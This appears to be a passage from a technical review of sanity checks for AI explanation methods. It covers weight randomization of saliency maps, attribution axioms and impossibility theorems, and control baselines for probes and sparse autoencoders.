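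They then built a harder task from small ImageNet photographs. Each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from a second group, such as a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained to about 77 percent accuracy on this task. It highlighted both objects for a random network and for one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

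These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The evidence is example maps, not similarity scores over many images, so it doesn't show how reliably the method responds. The original failures also remain, since someone who uses Guided Backpropagation on an ordinary classifier may still get the same map they would get from a random network. Experiments with planted bugs test more directly whether the method helps people find faults.

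The results depend on the network's design as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the visible changes in the maps, giving higher scores to methods that were more sensitive to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1.

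EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient there. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that raised SSIM. Padmanabhan and colleagues used only 15 images, and without a threshold for passing the weight test, their verdicts were inconsistent. They write in one place that every method passed the test and in another that Faster R-CNN failed it.

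### Noise scores best

A method can also get a good score for the wrong reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the SSIM formula and found that it rewards noise. For patches A and B at the same place in two maps, the formula is

SSIM = (2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) × (2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

Here μA and μB are the average scores in the patches, σA² and σB² are their variances, and σAB is their covariance, which is high when the two patches have bright and dark pixels in the same places. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero.

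Suppose the averages are equal, so that the left-hand fraction is 1, both variances are 0.05, and C2 is 0.0009. One method produces random noise, so its maps before and after randomization have a covariance of zero and an SSIM of 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009. Another method produces an informative map that retains some of the image's structure after randomization, with a covariance of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.0609 / 0.1009, or about 0.60. Lower similarity is better in this test, so the random noise scores much better than the informative map.

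Binder and colleagues proved more generally that if the averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Adding noise to an informative method therefore improves its score. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.05 to each informative map in the example would lower their SSIM from 0.60 to 0.30, although the noise would contain no information about the network.

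The problem affects real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. When a gradient map scores better than a smoother map, the test cannot show whether the weights or the noise caused the difference.

### Randomizing the upper layers leaves much intact

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers have been randomized. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the model's output, whether the upper layers' weights are trained or random. A faithful map will give that pixel a score of zero in both cases, so the two maps will agree on it.

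They demonstrated this with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, by keeping its lower layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest five times. They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs. Features such as the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out before and after randomization, while grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant.

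Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues compared two groups of inputs to a neuron, with every activation in one group at least K times as large as any in the other. They derived the probability that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one when the weights are random. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this probability is at most about 3 percent. The proof covers only a single neuron, but the VGG-16 maps suggest that something similar happens in whole networks.

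Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer's weights does not affect the copy. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, which has many skip connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. The network's behavior had not changed much, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

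These arguments explain high similarity partway through the cascade better than at the end. Once every layer is random, no trained lower layers remain to preserve anything. Guided Backpropagation's maps still looked the same at that point, so Binder and colleagues have not fully explained its failure.

They do give a reason not to discard the method on this evidence alone. In a separate test, they blurred the patches that a map scored highest and measured how quickly the network's confidence in the class fell. It fell much faster with maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP than with maps from the gradient or Integrated Gradients, which reverses the ranking from weight randomization. But blurring creates unnatural images, and the results depend on how the researcher alters them. Several members of the team also helped invent LRP, which benefits from the comparison, although this does not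 affect the proofs.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the similarity score should "only be used as a binary test" of whether randomization has any effect, not for ranking the methods that pass.

### Repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps from 50 copies of the image, each with small random changes, before comparing them. It also randomizes the model from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers do not preserve the original structure. Averaging raised the SSIM of gradient maps considerably but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts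 for only a small part of that gap.

The efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's scores into bins and calculate the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is

(entropy after randomization − entropy before) / entropy before.

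For example, if the trained network's map has half its pixels in each of two bins, its entropy is 0.69. If the random network's map is spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the result is 1. A positive result is good because a random network's output contains less information, so a faithful map of it should look less orderly.

On this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. Hedström and colleagues also included a method that assigns scores at random, which should come last. This random method ranked lower than on the original test, but in some settings it still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image) or one form of LRP. The efficient test also misses changes in where the scores are, because entropy ignores location. If randomization moved all the high scores from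 a dog to the cat beside it, the result would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each gave stable results after minor changes to the image or network and different results after disruptive ones. They combined these checks into a reliability score with a maximum of 1. In each of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, a revised test scored highest, but many margins were small and no test scored above 0.74.

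Every saliency method they examined produced at least slightly different maps after randomization, so all of them passed the binary form of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) had also reported that every method it compared passed full randomization on a small synthetic task. The check rejects almost no methods when used as a yes-or-no test, and it rewards noise when used to rank them.

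### Measures and controls in recent work

Results from 2026 show that the outcome of the test can still depend on the choice of measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports several measures for the same 28 pairs of maps, each pair with one map from before full randomization and one from after. Cosine similarity is 1 when the scores in the two maps are proportional. Overlap is the share of the top 10 percent of image areas that the two maps have in common, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

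| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE fails completely and Integrated Gradients does best when maps are compared by cosine similarity, but RISE does best and Integrated Gradients worst when they are compared by overlap. The results differ because cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all nearly equal. For example, the scores 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 have a cosine similarity of more than 0.999 with the same scores in reverse order, although their rank correlation is −1. Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it is sensitive to tiny, unimportant differences in a nearly flat map.

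A better design also measures how similar the maps from two untrained networks are. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for Integrated Gradients on a weather-forecasting network. It randomizes all the weights at once, using five different random seeds, and compares the trained network's map with each random network's map, the random networks' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input. The trained network's maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to one another. This held for a forecast of Hurricane Laura, for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 predictions with the largest errors.

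Comparing two random networks' maps provides the threshold that the 2018 test lacked. If the similarity is 0.3 between the trained and random networks' maps and 0.6 between two random networks' maps, training has changed the map. If both figures are 0.3, training may have made no difference. The comparison also detects a method that draws pure noise, because its maps for two random networks differ as much as its maps for a trained network and a random one. The comparison doesn't show that the trained network's map is correct.

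Other recent papers use the older test more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascade on 565 images and warns that similarity can stay "deceptively high" because the image's structure and the sizes of the activations survive. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 had almost no effect on SplitLRP, a proposed method. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99. The paper reports this unfavorable result, cites the test's known shortcomings and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

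### How a pass became a seal of approval

Developers began to treat the test as a target soon after it appeared. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing methods so that the classes compete for each pixel, which removes some pixels from the map. The modified methods pass the test that the originals failed. This may be a real improvement, but a pass is weaker evidence once people design methods to pass, because useless methods will then pass more often.

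Other papers treated passing the check as evidence that a method is reliable in general. *SUNY* (2023) describes the check as a way to validate whether a method is a "reliable explanation". It applies cascading randomization to VGG-16 for one example image and concludes that the method passes because the maps change. At most, this shows that the maps for that image depend on the weights.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) is a more explicit example. It presents an image classifier that adds up separate contributions from each patch of the image. When the researchers randomized the classifier's weights, the correlation between the old and new maps fell below 0.5 and then leveled off. They write that this low similarity suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion doesn't follow, since maps of random dots would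 have had an even lower correlation. The paper has better evidence elsewhere. Its maps come directly from the sum that produces the class score, and removing the highlighted patches makes the classifier's confidence fall quickly.

Careful wording about what these tests show is also common. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) claims only that its successful cascade is evidence of dependence on learned parameters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, warns that a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be uninformative for later tasks. But the checklist's comparison of methods includes Guided Backpropagation's failure, although Yona and Greenfeld had shown five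 years earlier that this result depends on the task.

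## Axioms for feature attribution and what they leave open

Weight randomization is an experiment, so its result can depend on the network, the images and the similarity measure. An axiom for feature attribution is also meant as a necessary condition, but researchers check it by proof. The result holds for every model and input that meets the proof's assumptions, and no one has to choose a threshold. A proof can't show that a user's task requires the axiom, or that a method satisfying it will help.

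In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of would have given ambiguous results. For example, if altering the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the class score, the score may have dropped because those pixels mattered or only because the altered image is unnatural.

### The axioms and Integrated Gradients

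Several of the axioms refer to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the main axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in only one feature and F(x) differs from F(x′), that feature gets a nonzero score. A second part, also known as the dummy axiom, gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output.
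- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

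The plain gradient breaks the sensitivity axiom. For example, the output of the one-variable model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The output changes by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, so the axiom requires a nonzero score for x. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0.

Integrated Gradients uses the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

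IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In ordinary networks with many features, the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores add up to the change in the output. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores still add up to roughly this change, and using more steps if they don't.

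DeepLIFT, another attribution method, breaks implementation invariance. It replaces the gradient of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. The following two networks always give the same output:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the features in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Whether the attributions should differ depends on the task, as it does for networks that agree only on one dataset. But an auditor loses less here if a method gives both networks the same attributions, because the two networks produce the same output for every input.

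The paper also describes a case in which Integrated Gradients helped find a flaw in a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the way the architecture combined information about atoms and pairs of atoms. For someone who wants to debug a network, this case is better evidence that the method is useful than any of the axioms, although the paper does not compare the method with other ways of finding the flaw.

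### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Many methods satisfy some of these axioms, so theorists have looked for a set that only one method satisfies. To argue for Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry as well. Both claims turned out to need further assumptions.

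Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project, which assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, so feature scores must be allowed to be negative, and some strange methods then satisfy the axioms too.

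For example, suppose a model multiplies x₁ by x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). One path goes counterclockwise all the way around the unit square, then along the bottom and up the right side. This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising x₁ never lowers the output in the square.

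Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such methods with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as the features move from their baseline toward their input values. They prove that any method satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom is an average of path methods along whose paths no feature reverses direction. The proof covers very smooth models and, under a technical condition, ReLU networks.

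The second claim fails because symmetry restricts a path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method could follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) rule out such methods by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that follow a single path without doubling back, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive Integrated Gradients from other sets of axioms, but think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best.

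Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In feature attribution, the features are the players. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, over all n! orders in which n features could join:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all orders

Here S is the set of features that joined before feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that no other rule satisfies the dummy axiom, linearity and the game-theory versions of symmetry and completeness. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a similar theorem for SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values, from a slightly different list of axioms.

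Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can each be the unique method that satisfies a set of axioms because their uniqueness theorems make different assumptions. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Changing one feature from its baseline value to its input value leaves the output at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, along which x₁ is the smaller feature, so it attributes the full change of 1 to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

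### What stands in for an absent feature

The Shapley theorem takes v as given, but a trained model usually can't run with a feature missing, so a researcher has to choose what replaces it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports that different choices give very different scores, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". It proposes always using a fixed baseline and proves a separate uniqueness result for that method.

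Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, compare two common choices. The conditional version replaces absent features with values that are likely given the features that are present. The interventional version draws the replacements without regard to the features that are present. Suppose that a model simply outputs x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that x₂ is always a copy of x₁. For an input of (1, 1), the two versions give:

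| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v with no features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. If the researcher omits x₂ from the feature list, the score of x₁ doubles, although the model has not changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different scores, depending on whether they list a sensitive feature's proxy separately.

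The interventional version avoids this problem but runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. The scores then depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building a model that discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the artificial combinations, so its SHAP scores look fair.

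The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone asking which inputs a model uses has reason to prefer the interventional version, while someone looking for proxies for race may want the conditional one. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used SHAP software is interventional and that SHAP's creators favor this version for its causal interpretation.

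Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with its baseline. A black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, which is misleading if, for example, the network recognizes a blackbird by its color. Lundstrom and colleagues list several proposed remedies, including averaging the results for black and white baselines, using training images as baselines, and gradually removing blur from the image.

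Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose class score is near zero, but they warn that this isn't enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope could make its score for "elephant" zero, and an explanation that used the altered photograph as its baseline could show artifacts from it. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, although they accept that both a black image and random noise qualify.

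### The input-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) turn the choice of baseline into a sanity check. They add the same constant image to every input, then adjust the first layer's biases (the constants it adds to its weighted sums) to cancel the change. The new network has the same weights, gradients and predictions as the original. They argue that a reliable method should therefore produce the same saliency maps for both networks, a and they call this requirement input invariance.

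For example, a model that computes 3x outputs 3 when x = 1. If we subtract 1 from every input and change the model to 3x + 3 to compensate, the input becomes 0 and the output is still 3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 3 before the shift and 0 after it, because the input now equals the baseline. If the baseline is instead the lowest value in the data, it moves from 0 to −1 with the shift, and the score stays at 3.

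On MNIST digits, Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation maps, and Integrated Gradients maps with a black image as the baseline stayed the same. Integrated Gradients maps with a baseline of zeros changed, as did maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input. They then added the same faint, hand-drawn cat to every digit instead. The cat appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline, although the network ignored it.

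One objection to the test is that it changes what the input is compared with, as well as the input itself. After the MNIST shift, zero is the value of a white pixel, so one map compares the digit with black and the other compares it with white. A fair comparison would shift the baseline along with the input. Affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list among the properties of Integrated Gradients, then guarantees identical scores. This also holds when the shift adds the cat, if the new baseline is a black image with the same cat added.

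Kindermans and colleagues partly accept this point. They note that many of the methods would pass if normalizing the data removed the shift, but that normalization would not cancel every possible transformation. The test therefore shows that a default baseline such as all zeros can produce a misleading map when someone has encoded the data differently, and that the problem would be hard to notice with audio or text. It does not show that Integrated Gradients is wrong for a stated baseline. Guided Backpropagation passes this test but failed weight randomization, which illustrates that passing one test is weak evidence that a method will pass another.

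### Why a score may not answer the user's question

Even with an agreed baseline, a score that satisfies completeness may not show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Suppose that f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method with a baseline of 0 must give x a score of 1 for both functions at x = 1. But f has a slope of 1 there and g has a slope of −2, so raising x to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and reduces g to 0.77. A user could predict the direction of each change from the gradient but not from the score.

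A score of zero can mislead too. The function 4x − 4x² is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets a score of 0, even though the output is falling steeply at x = 1. Functions that behave the same near x = 1 can also give x different scores. A third function might equal x near 1 but equal 2 at the baseline, which would give x a score of −1 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues describe how a Shapley value could mislead someone who wants a better result from an automated decision. A model gives each person a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. The person might reasonably conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the highest score the model can give.

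### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such examples exist for every input and every kind of local behavior, under three conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score must be the one its own function would give. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
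- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline is not confined to the neighborhood the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that neighborhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this for piecewise linear behavior.

The first theorem that follows from these conditions is that, for any local behavior and any score, some model in the family has both. The score alone therefore cannot rule out any local behavior.

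They then describe the user's problem as a hypothesis test. For example, the first hypothesis might be that raising a loan applicant's income increases the predicted chance of approval, and the second that it reduces it. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both figures are for the model on which the rule does worst. The main theorem is that, for every rule,

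specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that ignores the scores and randomly rejects the first hypothesis 30 percent of the time does equally well, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The proof uses two models with the same score, one satisfying each hypothesis. A rule that uses only the score must reject with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. No such rule can therefore guarantee a likelihood ratio above 1 for every model in the family.

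This is a worst-case result, and a user with a particular trained network may do better. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, the user can determine its behavior exactly from the scores. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem is not confined to rare models. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, any complete and linear method gives a score with the wrong sign at x = 1 between 25 and 50 percent of the time. With n = 2 and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31 percent of draws.

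The theorem does not apply to every attribution method. The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. They also prove that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at this task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore overstates the result by citing it as proof that no attribution method satisfies intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

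### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five methods on five tabular and three image datasets to see whether real networks are easier to explain than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test inputs per network. They found the correct answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recording the output. They then measured how well the methods' scores predicted whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

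SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's lowest value. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. All three rely on the model's behavior near the input, and LIME does so by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs there. On the images, all five methods did about as well as guessing. The image results may be less relevant to how people use saliency maps, because they concern individual pixels and people usually look at whole regions.

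Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a user can try n random values of that feature and see whether the output changes. Suppose that the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, that the user is interested in a range of width δ, and that the smallest change that matters is ε. This test never reports a dependence that does not exist, and the probability that it detects a real one is at least

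1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough to detect a dependence 92 percent of the time. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations and gives no such guarantee, though it scores all features at once.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a dependence on ten pixels in a watermark more than 90 percent of the time takes about 20,000 queries. At the same rate of growth, 20 pixels would take about 200 million. Querying is therefore a strong black-box baseline for questions about a few features, and an attribution method has to beat it to be useful for those questions. For questions about thousands of pixels, a user needs a more efficient search or a better idea of which pixels to vary.

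### Replies and later work

Defenders argue that critics expect the wrong thing from axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a theorem about a method holds for every dataset, unlike a benchmark result. When two methods disagree, it says, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each satisfies different axioms and the user has to choose between them. On this view, the impossibility theorems make that choice explicit.

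This is a good defense of axioms as a way to define what a score means. Someone who wants to divide an insurance premium among a customer's characteristics needs the parts to add up, and completeness guarantees that they will. But the customer may want to know which change would lower the premium, and scores that satisfy completeness can't reliably show that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew this kind of conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

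Some researchers think the axioms are too strict. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that when a model is nearly linear, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom force the scores to be close to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, the resulting maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. Their bound on how far the scores can deviate from this product depends on the model's curvature and the number of features, so it may allow a wide range of scores for a deep image classifier. Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds a model's scores from those of very simple functions.

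*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem extends beyond complete methods. It calls an explanation informative if knowing the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. The measure is Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a set of functions can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative if the functions are known to have small gradients and little curvature.

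The definition is demanding, because a gradient that is uninformative in this sense still gives the correct slope at one point. The result matters more for an auditor who wants to use the explanation of one decision to infer how a model treats other people. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations informative by guaranteeing that they hold throughout a region around the input.

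Correlated features make attribution difficult even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a score for each separate feature can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers rankings of features across different training runs. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely mainly on the first and another, equally accurate model on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it can't also be stable. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. "Complete" appears to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes them more stable, but the correlated features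 then tie. That may suit a scientist studying the data, but an engineer debugging one model needs to know which of the two features it uses.

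## Random baselines for tools that read language models

A linear probe can identify the part of speech of 97.2 percent of words from activations in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe of the same kind reaches 96.3 percent when the layers that combine each word with its context have random weights, so the high accuracy alone is weak evidence that those layers learned grammar. Comparisons with null models like this one test whether a method would produce similar results if there were nothing to find.

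It is hard to ensure that a random baseline contains nothing for a tool to find. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, and a tool may correctly describe that dependence.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) reported the ELMo figures in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe can learn a task by itself. If the activations reveal which word the model is processing, a flexible enough probe can memorize that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is usually a noun, even if the model does not represent parts of speech.

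To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The tags in this control task are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
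|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on parts of speech, and it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Its advantage may therefore come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Cutting the hidden units to 10 raised selectivity and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

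Selectivity can also distinguish between representations on which probes are similarly accurate. Linear probes reach 96.6 percent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on random layers, but their selectivity is 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on random layers. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the trained layer depend less on recognizing individual words, so they must be using something the layer learned.

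Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, because activations that make words easy to recognize also make the random tags easier to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model, and finds that it gets 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggest the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations than as an absolute measure of a probe's quality.

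Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes several at once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will have the desired effect when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing an activation's position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognize positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves the position informative but removes any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes must therefore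 have detected something besides position.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe starts with a concept the researcher chose, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of features that someone still has to interpret. Researchers usually automate the interpretation. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high auto-interpretability score.

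Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether auto-interpretability scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model: the models before training, models with all their weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and models that kept only their trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input). In many settings, the random and trained models had similar auto-interpretability scores and similar results on standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

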